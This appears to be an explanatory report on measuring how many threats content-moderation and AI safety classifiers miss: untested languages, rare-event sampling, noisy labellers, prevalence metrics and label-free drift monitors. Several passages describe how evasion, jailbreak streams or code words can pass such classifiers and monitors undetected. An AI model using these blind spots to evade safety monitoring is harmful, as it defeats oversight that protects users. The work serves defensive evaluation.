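Benchmarks don't measure what happens to users after a classifier makes its decision. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025), a nonprofit in Washington, spent 18 months studying moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. Maghrebi Arabic is a group of North African dialects with about 100 million speakers, according to an estimate cited in the Internet Society Foundation's *Content Moderation in the Global South* (2025).

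The first case study was Elswah's *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (2024). Thakur, CDT's research director, summarises its findings in *New CDT research report*. Inadequate training data for the dialects and a lack of diversity in the teams building language technology significantly affect the accuracy of automated moderation. Users often disguise words because they believe platforms censor political speech. They also organise mass reporting because the ordinary reporting tools are ineffective.

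The finding about reporting matters for the threats platform because the report button is its main safeguard besides the classifier. If reports in Maghrebi Arabic get little attention, users of that language lose both safeguards, even if the two share no software. Mass reporting also makes the number of reports an unreliable measure of how much the classifier misses, because that number can reflect how well a group is organised.

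The draft standard's entry for "Arabic" has a related weakness. A classifier could meet the limit on test threats drawn mostly from Egypt and the Gulf but still miss most threats in Moroccan or Algerian dialect. The standard should name the dialects and scripts it covers.

Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025), in *Think Outside the Data*, studied the same four languages from the developers' side by interviewing 22 AI experts who work on detecting harmful content. Interviews can suggest why a classifier fails and which users to ask about it, but measuring its miss rate requires a sample of posts with reliable labels.

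### Languages without a test set

Finding people to label a test can be difficult. Tasawong and colleagues found no qualified annotators for Laos, Cambodia, Brunei or East Timor. Abdullahi and colleagues had one volunteer for each of four languages, who checked 20 items, and no human validators for the others.

This is a weaker excuse for a large company, at least in languages with many speakers. Azime and colleagues employed three annotators and a coordinator per language and obtained about 2,000 labelled prompts in each. But an AI model wrote those prompts, and a platform needs real threats, which take much longer to find.

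AI models could do some of the labelling. Azime and colleagues used them to judge chatbots' answers. Even after repeated attempts, Gemini 3.8 Flash returned no judgement for 5% of unsafe English prompts and 36% of unsafe African-language ones. GPT-5.6 Sol almost always returned one, and human reviewers agreed with 87% to 96% of its labels in Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba. But labels that are wrong up to 13% of the time are still too inaccurate for checking whether a classifier misses more than 13% of threats.

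Until a test set exists for a language, that language is an operating condition in which nobody has verified the barrier. The classifier may work well in it, but the platform has no evidence either way. A platform can deal with such a language in three main ways.

**The platform can exclude the language from its claim** by stating that it relies on the classifier only in the languages it has tested. This is honest, but the main objection is that it requires almost nothing of the platform. In the example at the start of this section, users would still receive 335 undetected threats a day in the weak language. A company could also meet any standard by shortening its list of languages. Public reporting would discourage this, but the EU's Digital Services Act requires accuracy figures only for official EU languages, which leaves out almost every language discussed here.

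The platform could **send the posts to people**, but if 5% of all posts are in the weak language, reviewers would have to read 500,000 a day. The team in the running example could read about 21,000 more, or 4% of them. If chosen at random, those would contain about 14 of the 335 missed threats. The platform could find more by starting with user reports and the highest-scoring posts. Reviewers would also have to know the language, and such people may be as hard to find as test labellers.

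A company can restrict its service in languages it hasn't tested. A chatbot can decline requests in such a language, and a platform can stop recommending posts in it to strangers or delay its launch in a new country. The company can reduce harm this way without measuring the miss rate. But speakers get a more limited service because the company hasn't invested in their language, and for Maghrebi Arabic that could affect tens of millions of people. Some would switch to another language or to Latin letters, where the classifier may be no better.

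All three options require the platform to identify a post's language, which is hardest when posts are short, romanised or mixed. Treating posts in an unidentified language as untested too would be safer. Otherwise someone who usually writes threats in English could get them past the classifier by mixing in a few words of another language.

A reasonable compromise would be for the platform to exclude the language from the claim immediately, have reviewers who can read it prioritize its user reports, and hold back recommendations to strangers until a test set is ready. The platform should set a deadline for the test set, because an exclusion with no consequences for the platform can easily become permanent.

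## How can the miss rate be measured when harmful items are rare?

A test set in any language needs both threats the classifier caught and threats it missed, in roughly the proportions in which they occur. The missed ones are hard to find. In the running example, they make up 1,000 of each day's 9,891,100 unflagged posts, or about one in 10,000.

### What flagged posts can't reveal

Reviewers who check the day's 108,900 flagged posts find 9,000 threats. They would find the same 9,000 whether users had posted 10,000 threats that day (a 10% miss rate) or 18,000 (a 50% miss rate). Checking more flagged posts gives a more exact estimate of the classifier's precision, but it doesn't measure the miss rate.

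Removal counts also don't show how much harmful content was missed. *Measuring Risk* (2026), from KGI, a research institute at Georgetown University, cites Meta's report that Facebook removed 6.8 million pieces of content about suicide, self-injury and eating disorders in early 2025, 98.9% of them through proactive detection. KGI asks whether that is a lot or a little, which nobody can answer without knowing how much remained. Facebook (2021) conceded that its proactive rate for hate speech, which had risen from 23.6% to over 97%, has the same limitation. That rate is the share of removed content that the company found before users reported it, so it would also rise if users stopped reporting.

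User reports reveal some misses. Snap's *Transparency Report* (2026) lists 153,715 enforcement actions for threats and violence after user reports in the second half of 2025, and only 44,252 after automated detection. The automated tools evidently missed a lot, although they may not scan everything that users can report. Neither count includes threats that both the tools and the users missed.

### Sampling the unflagged posts

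The direct solution is to draw a random sample of unflagged posts, have trained reviewers label them, and scale up. If N is the number of unflagged posts, n the size of the sample and k the number of threats in it, then:

estimated misses M = N × k / n

estimated miss rate = M / (M + C)

C is the number of threats that reviewers confirmed among the flagged posts. The sample must include posts that users later reported or authors deleted, because leaving them out would make the miss rate look too low.

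A sample of 100,000 unflagged posts contains about 10 threats. Scaled up to all 9,891,100 unflagged posts, that is about 989 misses a day, and a miss rate of 989 / 9,989, or 9.9%. This estimate is close to the truth, but another sample could easily have contained 6 threats or 15. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events, gives a 95% interval of 4.8 to 18.4 for the expected number of threats when 10 are found. That corresponds to 474 to 1,819 misses a day, or a miss rate between 5% and 17%. The draft standard's limit of 13% is well inside this range, so we can't tell from this sample whether the classifier meets it.

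Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many posts. The review team can label about 21,000 extra posts a day, so a sample of 100,000 would take about five days. To collect the 1,000 random threats that the draft standard requires for one language, reviewers would have to label about a million posts, which would take nearly seven weeks at that rate.

### When labelling errors outnumber the misses

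These figures assume that reviewers make no mistakes. Suppose they wrongly mark 0.1% of harmless posts as threats, which would be an excellent error rate by most standards. The sample contains 99,990 harmless posts, so they would report about 100 false misses along with the 10 real ones, and the estimated miss rate would rise from 10% to 55%.

Missed threats distort the count much less than false positives do. If reviewers overlook a tenth of the real threats, the count falls from 10 to 9. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the same asymmetry at the image-sharing platform Pinterest. When 0.1% of content violates a policy, a labeller with a false-positive rate of 0.1% roughly doubles the measured figure. Sampling only unflagged posts makes the problem about ten times worse,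 because the classifier has already removed nine tenths of the threats.

Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978, for medical screening tests. Let θ be the true share of threats in the sampled posts, r the share of real threats that labellers recognise and f the share of harmless posts that they wrongly mark. The share they mark, p, is then:

p = rθ + f(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives in the same way for language models that act as labellers:

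θ = (p − f) / (r − f)

In the example, p is 0.11% and f is 0.1%. If labellers recognise every real threat, θ comes to 0.01%, or 10 threats in 100,000 posts, which is correct.

But the correction only removes the false misses on average. Even when f is known exactly, the count of 110 varies by about 21 either way through chance, so the corrected count could be anywhere from zero to 31, and the miss rate anywhere from zero to 25%. If the platform estimates f from 10,000 harmless posts, of which labellers wrongly marked 10 as harmful, the true f could be anything from 0.05% to 0.18%. The platform would then need to subtract between 48 and 184 false misses to find 10 real ones. Estimating the number of false misses to within 5 would require about 1.5 million posts already known to be harmless.

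*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a way to divide limited calibration labels between correct and incorrect examples to shorten the interval. When violations are rare, Dobi and colleagues use most of their calibration labels on harmless examples, because most of the uncertainty comes from f.

Borrowing r and f from another test is also risky. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studied language models that grade other models' answers. When it used one set of error rates to correct the grades of two models, the results for biology questions put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. A platform could make a similar mistake by measuring f on posts of all kinds. The classifier has already flagged many of the harmless posts that look most like threats, so labellers probably make fewer false marks on the unflagged posts. The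 measured f would then be too high for those posts, and the platform would subtract too much.

Fiedler recommends checking the true positive rate minus the false positive rate (r − f) before trusting a correction, because dividing by a small number magnifies every error. That check would not reveal the problem here. With r at 100% and f at 0.1%, the difference is 99.9 percentage points, but the correction still fails because f is ten times the share of items that are threats.

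Reviewing the marked posts a second time is usually a better remedy, and 110 posts take little work to review. If the second reviewers' mistakes were independent of the first reviewers', practically all the false misses would disappear. In practice both groups will make mistakes on the same ambiguous posts. Dobi and colleagues report that their labeller's false positives are mostly borderline material. If the second reviewers repeat only one in ten of the mistakes, 10 false misses remain, as many as there are real ones.

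### Sampling suspicious posts more heavily

Most of the labelling effort goes on posts that are obviously harmless. A platform can find more misses with the same effort by sampling more heavily from posts that scored just below the threshold, then giving each sampled post a weight to compensate. If post i had a probability πᵢ of entering the sample, and yᵢ is 1 for a threat and 0 otherwise, the estimate is a sum over the sampled posts:

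M = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

A threat with a one-in-two chance of selection counts as two threats, and one with a one-in-196 chance counts as 196. This inverse-probability estimate is right on average even if the scores are poor, as long as every post has some chance of selection.

A method that is right on average can still often produce a confidence interval that excludes the true figure. Suppose the 100,000 highest-scoring unflagged posts contain 900 of the day's 1,000 missed threats, and the other 9.79 million unflagged posts contain the remaining 100. Reviewers label 50,000 posts from each group. In the first group they find about 450 missed threats, which scales up to 900 for the whole group. In the second they find half a threat on average, and about six times in ten they find none. When they find none, the estimate is about 900 missed threats, with a calculated 95% interval of roughly 840 to 960.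 That interval excludes the true figure of 1,000, and nothing in the sample would reveal the error.

By the rule of three, if something never occurs in n independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its probability is below about 3/n. (The exact limit is the p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.) If no threats are found in 50,000 low-scoring posts, one can therefore be 95% confident that their share is below about 0.006%, which still allows for about 590 threats among the 9.79 million.

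A platform should keep part of its sample completely random so that the sample can include threats that score near zero. These include the wordings that determined users look for, and probably many threats in languages the classifier handles poorly. The platform could also use a different model to choose some posts, since that model may give low scores to different posts.

Pinterest samples each item with a probability proportional to its views × (sᵞ + ε), where s is a model's risk score. The exponent γ sets how strongly the sample favours high scores, and the small constant ε keeps every item's chance above zero. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, γ = 1 made the interval around the estimate 46% narrower than sampling by views alone. With γ = 4, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with γ = 1, because a few items with very large weights dominated each estimate. On Pinterest, using the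 scores multiplied the share of violating items in the sample by 6 to 11.

They also simulated a risk model that had become much less accurate. The estimates stayed correct on average and the intervals widened by 63%, which is reassuring for ordinary drift. But the violating items' scores still centred on 0.5 in that simulation. They did not test a cluster of violations scored near zero, which is the case that should worry a platform most.

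### Language models as labellers

A language model can label far more posts than a human review team. Dobi and colleagues describe Pinterest's system, which has run daily for over a year and labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each of three policy areas. They put its cost at less than a tenth of the cost of human review.

The choice of labelling model affects the measured miss rate. Dobi and colleagues compared several models with a single trained reviewer, using experts' decisions as the correct answers. In one policy area Claude Opus 4.6 recognised 14 percentage points fewer violations than the reviewer, while in another Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 8 points more. A majority vote of three models came closer to the reviewer, at 5 points fewer in the first area and 0.4 fewer in the second. A platform's measured miss rate could therefore change when it switches labelling models,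 or when a vendor updates one without notice, even if the classifier stays the same. Pinterest has people check a random part of each sample.

Prediction-powered inference makes more systematic use of such a check. People and the model both label a small random sample, and the model alone labels a large one. Fiedler gives the formula for a refined version called PPI++, which in words is:

estimate = people's share in the small sample + λ × (model's share in the large sample − model's share in the small sample)

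Each "share" is the proportion of posts marked as threats. If the model marks a larger share of posts in the small sample than in the large one, the small sample probably contains unusually many threats by chance, and the formula lowers the estimate. The model's systematic errors appear in both of its shares and cancel on average. The multiplier λ depends on how useful the model's labels turn out to be, and when λ is zero, those labels don't affect the estimate. In Fiedler's simulations, this formula's intervals stayed close to their stated 95% reliability even with a poor labeller, while the Rogan–Gladen intervals sometimes did not.

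For rare threats, though, the method can be safe but of little use. Suppose people label 100,000 unflagged posts and a model labels those and another million. If the model recognises 90% of threats and wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless posts as threats, the best choice of λ narrows the interval by only about 3%. If it wrongly marks 0.001%, the best λ narrows the interval by about half. The formula also treats people's labels as correct, so it would not remove the 100 false misses from the earlier example.

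The labelling model should also be unrelated to the classifier. If the platform trained its classifier on a language model's labels and then uses the same model to look for misses, the two will tend to miss the same threats. Pinterest keeps its labelling model separate from the models it uses to enforce its rules.

### Seeded threats and red-team sets

Testers can write and post their own threats, whose labels they already know, instead of searching for rare real ones. By the rule of three, to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is under 1%, they need about 300 independent threats with no misses, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. If the classifier misses one, they need about 470 in total. Showing that the miss rate is under 0.1% would take about 3,000 with no misses.

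The classifier in the running example misses one in ten threats even when it is working properly, so it would almost never catch 300 in a row. The rule is more relevant to claims of near-perfect performance, such as those a chatbot developer might make about detecting requests for help with biological weapons.

Independent test items are hard to obtain. Three hundred rewordings of one threat are closer to one test than to 300, because a classifier that catches one will probably catch most of the others. A test result applies only to the population that the threats came from.

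| Source of test threats | What its miss rate describes |
|---|---|
| Random sample of live posts | Threats that people currently post |
| Seeded test posts | Threats that the testers thought of |
| Red-team set | Threats written to get past the classifier |

These rates can differ widely, just as Kramár and colleagues' probe missed far more newly written attacks than known ones. Seeded posts are still the cheapest way to discover that a route is unscreened or that reviewers never receive what the classifier flags, and a red-team set gives some idea of how much worse the miss rate could get. Neither can replace random sampling for checking the draft standard's limit on misses.

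### Weighting by views

Large platforms that publish figures of this kind mostly count views rather than posts. Meta's *Prevalence* defines the measure as the estimated views of violating content divided by the estimated views of all content. If post i has vᵢ views and yᵢ is 1 when it breaks the rules:

prevalence = Σ vᵢyᵢ / Σ vᵢ

A violating post thus counts once for each view, so one that nobody sees doesn't count. Meta samples views, more heavily where violations are more likely, and people label the content. Two people may review the same item, with a third to break ties. YouTube's equivalent is the violative view rate. Google's *Transparency Report* explains that reviewers judge a sample of viewed videos to measure it. The first rate YouTube (2021) published was 0.16% to 0.18%. Snap uses the same name for its measure.

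| Platform and type of violation | Period | Share of views |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, violent and graphic content | April to June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% |
| Instagram, violent and graphic content | April to June 2026 | 0.14–0.15% |
| Facebook, adult nudity and sexual activity | April to June 2026 | 0.07–0.08% |
| Snapchat, all violations | July to December 2025 | About 0.01% |
| Snapchat, threats and violence | July to December 2025 | 0.00233% |

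Meta's figures come from its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). They cannot be compared with Snap's because each company applies its own rules to its own kind of content.

Snap's figure for threats is about one view in 43,000. A simple random sample would need about 16 million views to estimate a share that small to within 10% of its value. Snap reports the figure to three significant digits without an uncertainty interval. Meta gives only an upper limit for violations too rare to estimate.

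Prevalence is useful for tracking harm, but it does not measure the miss rate. The share of Facebook views with violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% in late 2025, and Meta attributes the rise to real-world events. Prevalence would rise in this way if a classifier missed the same proportion of a larger number of violating posts. It can also fall because the platform recommends violating posts to fewer people. A miss rate weighted by views would be more informative, but nobody can observe how many views a removed post would have had.

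Views are an especially poor measure of harm for threats. A threat that only its target reads may be more dangerous than an angry post with 50,000 views, but it adds almost nothing to prevalence. Meta's measure leaves out private conversations on Messenger and Instagram. For bullying and harassment, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* counts only cases that a reviewer can recognise without a deeper understanding of the context, which would exclude many threats.

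Meta's intervals account only for sampling error. In late 2025 the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, a shift larger than the width of either interval. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes this to better reviewer training and new review procedures, which changed how people labelled the samples. The report also says that Meta's next reports will reflect the use of AI tools in measuring prevalence, so the 2026 figures may not be fully comparable with earlier ones. Policy changes also affect the measured rate. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* notes that a stricter policy on online gambling slightly raised the violative view rate in 2025.

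### What can outsiders check?

Outsiders can check very little of how companies measure prevalence. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) identified only three companies that published prevalence, Facebook, YouTube and Snap, and found Facebook's exact method unclear. According to Facebook's *Exploring feedback from data and governance experts* (2019), independent experts who examined that method in 2019 received confidential details of how the company samples and labels content but no user data, so they could not relabel a sample themselves. A later assessment, whose scope Meta (2022) published, covered the company's controls over collecting, processing and reporting the data, which could be sound even if reviewers mislabel threats.

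Max Davy, a former trust and safety data scientist at the design company Canva, argues in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that platforms should have to publish precision, recall (one minus the miss rate) and prevalence, which EU law does not clearly require. Meta now publishes precision, which averaged around 91% on Facebook at the end of June 2026. It estimates this from content it has already acted on, so the figure does not measure how much harmful content it misses.

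A dispute over Facebook's hate speech figures shows how little can be concluded from the published numbers. In January 2025 Meta relaxed its rules and largely stopped removing hate speech automatically. In *Is Meta underreporting hate speech?*, the Online Hate Prevention Institute, an Australian charity, points out that removals fell by 79% while reported prevalence hardly changed. It concludes that either Meta had been removing huge amounts of content that nobody would have seen, or Meta's prevalence measure fails to capture what people see.

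Another possible explanation is that Meta now measures prevalence against the looser rules, as the digital rights group SMEX observes. Posts that those rules allow are neither removed nor counted, so removals can fall sharply and prevalence can stay level while users see more of what the old rules prohibited.

Researchers outside Meta have also tried to count harmful comments. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment*, reports a finding by the Center for Countering Digital Hate that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. Threatening comments aimed at US lawmakers rose from 1,800 to 7,600 after the policy change, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. These numbers are consistent with Meta's because comments to politicians are a tiny part of what people view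 on Facebook, and threats there could quadruple without changing a platform-wide percentage.

An outside verifier could resolve much of this by relabelling one of Meta's random samples under both the old and new rules. Pinterest already keeps the kind of records such a check needs. For every daily run, it stores the sampled items with their weights, the labels, and the versions of the policy, prompt and model, so a verifier with access could recompute any of its estimates. But Pinterest keeps its estimates for sensitive policies confidential.

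## Can drift be noticed without labelled data?

Labelling a random sample takes reviewers days, but the classifier already scores all ten million daily posts. A label-free monitor compares recent posts or scores with a reference sample from a period when the classifier worked well, and raises an alarm if the two differ too much. Some monitors also try to estimate how accurate the classifier still is.

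### Comparing old and new scores

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

F_old(z) is the share of old scores at or below z, and F_new(z) is the same share for new scores. Suppose five posts from last month scored 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.15, and five from today scored 0.06, 0.20, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.60. The table gives the gap between F_old(z) and F_new(z) at some of these scores.

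| z | Old scores at or below z | New scores at or below z | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40% | 0% | 0.4 |
| 0.10 | 80% | 20% | 0.6 |
| 0.15 | 100% | 20% | 0.8 |
| 0.35 | 100% | 60% | 0.4 |
| 0.60 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The largest gap is at 0.15, so D = 0.8. With samples this small, chance alone produces a distance of 0.8 or more about 8% of the time. With 100 scores in each sample, a distance above about 0.19 would trigger an alarm at the usual 5% level.

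Rare threats barely affect this statistic. If all 10,000 of the day's threats scored like harmless posts, the cumulative distribution would move by at most 0.001, because threats are only 0.1% of posts. Each sample would need about 3.7 million posts for a gap that small to be significant at the 5% level. The platform has that many posts, but the score distributions for a Monday and a Saturday probably differ by more than 0.001.

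Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares embeddings instead of scores, so it can detect a change in what people write about even if the scores stay the same:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are two different old posts, y and y′ are two different new ones, and k measures how similar two embeddings are. A common choice is k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones. The constant σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. If the average similarity is 0.6 within each sample and 0.4 between them, MMD² is 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.8 = 0.4. If nothing has changed, MMD² is close to zero. To choose an alarm level, engineers can shuffle posts between the two samples many times and record how large MMD² gets by chance.

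Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared many such tests on images and got the best results from tests on a classifier's own outputs. They warn that every summary of the inputs discards information, so some shifts will not change the summary. They consider such shifts unlikely unless someone causes them deliberately, but people who post threats may well do so.

### Estimating prevalence from the share of flagged posts

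If only the prevalence of threats has changed, a platform can calculate the new prevalence from the share of posts it flags. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, do this for any number of classes with a confusion matrix, which gives the probability of each prediction for each true class:

predicted shares = confusion matrix × true shares

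Inverting the matrix gives the true shares. For two classes, this is the Rogan–Gladen formula with the classifier as the labeller. On an ordinary day the platform flags 1.089% of posts, so the estimated prevalence is (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or 0.1%. If the flagged share rises to 1.89%, the estimate is 1%.

The method assumes that threats and harmless posts are each worded as they were before, that the old data contain every class that now occurs, and that the matrix is invertible, which here means that the classifier flags threats and harmless posts at different rates. More recent work, such as *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), still makes the assumption about wording.

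For a safety classifier, this assumption is the one most likely to fail. If the miss rate doubles to 20%, the flagged share falls to 1.079% and the formula gives a prevalence of 0.089%. The platform would conclude that threats had become 11% rarer, when the classifier was missing twice as many. A small change in the false-positive rate distorts the estimate even more. A rise from 1% to 1.1% more than doubles the estimated prevalence, to 0.21%. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) notes more generally that inverting the matrix can amplify slight errors in it.

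### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Suppose the classifier's scores are calibrated, meaning that 70% of the posts scored 0.7 are threats, and so on for every score. The sum of the scores in any group of posts is then the expected number of threats in it, which gives an estimate of the miss rate:

estimated miss rate = sum of scores of unflagged posts / sum of scores of all posts

However, the calibration has to be extremely good. In the running example, unflagged posts should score about 0.01% on average. If they scored 0.02% instead, the estimated miss rate would be 18% rather than 10%. The calibration also has to stay that good after the posts change, and it is uncertain whether it will.

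*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that relies less directly on calibration. It uses old labelled data to find a confidence level t such that the share of items below t equals the classifier's error rate. The method then estimates the error rate on new data as the share of new items below t. On a range of image and text datasets, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

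The method estimates overall error, but a platform needs the miss rate. The threats classifier misclassifies 1.009% of posts, and nearly all of these are harmless posts that it flags. If it missed twice as many threats, its overall error would rise only to 1.019%.

### Why unlabelled posts can't reveal every failure

A classifier's score depends only on the content of a post, x. Anything a monitor calculates from posts and scores therefore depends only on which posts arrive, or P(x). The miss rate also depends on P(y | x), the probability that a given text is a threat:

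miss rate = Σ P(x) P(y = 1 | x) m(x) / Σ P(x) P(y = 1 | x)

Let m(x) be 1 for texts that the classifier lets through and 0 for the rest. If P(y | x) changes and P(x) does not, the miss rate can change while every statistic of the inputs and scores keeps the same distribution.

Suppose a classifier misses 1,000 of the 10,000 threats posted each day. It also rightly lets through 1,000 posts a day that contain a phrase about sending flowers. A group then adopts the phrase as a threat and its innocent users drop it, but 1,000 posts a day still contain it. The classifier now misses 2,000 of 11,000 threats, so its miss rate has risen from 10% to 18%. The posts and their scores are the same as before, so more unlabelled data or a better test on that data would not reveal the change.

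Drift that changes the correct labels without changing how often any input appears is probably rare, since a new code word usually makes some phrase more common. Even then, a monitor without labels can only show that the phrase has become more common, not whether people are using it as a threat. User reports are more useful here because they give some information about the correct labels, although people may report only a few of the threats.

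Garg and colleagues prove that old labelled data and new unlabelled data determine a classifier's accuracy on the new data only if some assumption about the shift leaves just one possible P(y | x) for that data. Any method that estimates accuracy without new labels therefore depends on such an assumption, even if nobody states it.

Two reasonable assumptions can give very different answers. Suppose an old sample of 1,000 posts contains 100 threats, and a crude classifier flags every post containing the word "shoot". It flags 80 of the threats and 90 harmless posts. In a new sample of 1,000 posts, 310 contain the word.

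| Assumption | Threats in the new sample | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats are more common but people word them as before (prior shift) | 300 | 60 | 20% |
| Posts with and without the word are each as likely to be threats as before (covariate shift) | About 163 | About 17 | 10% |

Both rows fit the new posts perfectly, so only labels could show which is right. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for models that output a set of possible classes. It recommends stating the assumption, checking whether the available data are enough under it, and collecting new labels if not.

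### What happens when the assumption is wrong?

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) show in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* how badly an estimate can go wrong. Their model predicts which customers will cancel a music streaming subscription. In one test they made customers less active, and in another they simulated a software fault that wrongly recorded half of the customers as inactive. Both changes make the data look less active, but only the real drop in activity makes customers more likely to cancel.

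The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score for two estimators and for a baseline that assumes the score has not changed. Importance weighting, the reweighting method for covariate shift, assumes that the customers have changed. Optimal transport matches new records to old ones and assumes that only the way the data is recorded has changed.

| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
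|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each estimator did very well when its assumption held, but worse than no estimator when it did not. When both changes happened at once, assuming no change was the best of the three. Leest and colleagues propose reproducing both kinds of change on old labelled data, but this requires engineers to know which parts of the data pipeline have failed. A platform could plausibly know that its image-reading software has stopped extracting text, but is much less likely to know what a new phrase means.

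Another approach tries to raise an alarm only for harmful shifts. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) train a model whose last layer can produce many slightly different versions of its predictions. They measure how often each version disagrees with the main model and keep the highest rate. They raise an alarm if this rate is unusually high compared with the rates on familiar data.

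This method makes sense if a shift pushes inputs towards cases on which the model is unsure. It also addresses a problem with tests on individual input features. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) describes those tests as completely independent of performance and sometimes too sensitive. But the guarantees of Nguyen and colleagues hold only under assumptions about the shift, and they tested the method on medical data and photographs. If every version of a threats classifier takes the phrase about flowers for a harmless remark, their agreement won't reveal the error.

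### A KS monitor on safety classifiers

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested KS monitoring on four classifiers, including Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma. Each test began with 500 harmless prompts and then switched to 300 prompts of one of five other kinds, including rephrased harmful requests, prompts in mixed languages and known jailbreaks. The four classifiers, five kinds of prompt, 20 random orderings and two window sizes made 800 combinations, or cells.

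The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the same number from the start of the test. To set the alarm level, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the largest KS distance in each and took the 97th percentile of those distances.

The monitor passed in 694 cells (86.8%). To pass, it had to raise its first alarm after the switch and raise none on a matching stream with no switch. All 106 failures were false alarms, and the monitor missed no shifts. With a window of 100, the average delay was 39.7 prompts, but it varied a lot between classifiers. For rephrased requests, it averaged 28 prompts with one classifier and 86 with ShieldGemma.

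These results are good, but the task was easy because the switch replaced harmless prompts with mostly harmful ones. The equivalent on the threats platform would be a jump in prevalence from 0.1% to nearly 100%. Leong warns that the test measures "detection of a constructed change in score distribution, not of accuracy degradation". A classifier that gave every harmful prompt a high score, and so missed none, would also have triggered the alarm.

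The problem is especially clear with one kind of prompt, which placed harmful passages inside long harmless texts. The test software kept only the first 1,000 characters, which left nothing harmful in 200 of the 300 prompts. The monitor still raised alarms, so Leong treats these results as a test of detecting the harmless wrapping.

Smaller shifts were much harder to detect. In a simulation with one classifier, rephrased harmful requests had to make up 20% of traffic before the KS monitor detected at least 80% of the shifts. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) monitor, which adds up small deviations over time, reached the same detection rate at 4% but needed about 930 prompts. On the threats platform, 4% of traffic would be 400,000 threats a day, or 40 times the usual number. A platform that large could use far larger windows to detect smaller shifts, but it would then also detect more harmless shifts.

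False alarms could be the bigger practical problem. When Leong tested one classifier on a mixture of ordinary prompts, including creative writing and computer code, the KS monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the alarm level on a representative mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%. This repair is sensible, but if the classifier is already missing a new kind of threat when engineers collect the new reference sample, those misses will become part of the monitor's baseline.

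### Estimating whether each decision is wrong

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, estimate errors directly by adding two probes to an existing safety classifier. Both read the classifier's internal state. When the classifier classifies an item as safe, one probe estimates the probability that it has missed something harmful. When it classifies an item as unsafe, the other estimates the probability that it has blocked something harmless. Separate probes are needed because each decision can be wrong in only one of these ways. The probes learn from labelled examples of the operator's own policy. In the experiments, an AI model provided these labels, which matched human labels on 92% to 93% of items.

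The system can use the estimates to reverse decisions that are probably wrong. Across three classifiers and two datasets, it caught 29% to 81% of the harmful items that the classifiers had missed. It reduced the share of harmless items blocked in three of the six classifier-dataset pairs and raised it by up to 7 percentage points in the others. On the threats platform, an increase of 7 points would add about 700,000 wrong flags a day.

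The same estimates can reveal drift. A monitor counts how often the estimated probability of a correct decision falls below 50% and below 95%, separately for safe and unsafe decisions. A CUSUM test raises an alarm if any of these counts stays too high. The test could reveal misses that barely change the number of flagged items, if the probes detect something suspicious in them.

Sandoval and Topcu tested the monitor with ten categories of harm that the probes had not been trained on, mixing them one at a time into traffic screened by Llama Guard 3. The new category's share rose steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the share reached 11.5%. It raised false alarms in 14 of 90 runs without drift.

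A much simpler KS monitor on the classifier's scores did about as well. It also detected the drift in all 100 runs, at a typical share of 13.4%, and had no false alarms. An adapted version of Garg and colleagues' method raised a false alarm in all 90 clean runs. On these results, a platform that only needs to detect drift has little reason to prefer the more complicated system. That system's main advantage is that engineers can update the probes after an alarm without changing the classifier.

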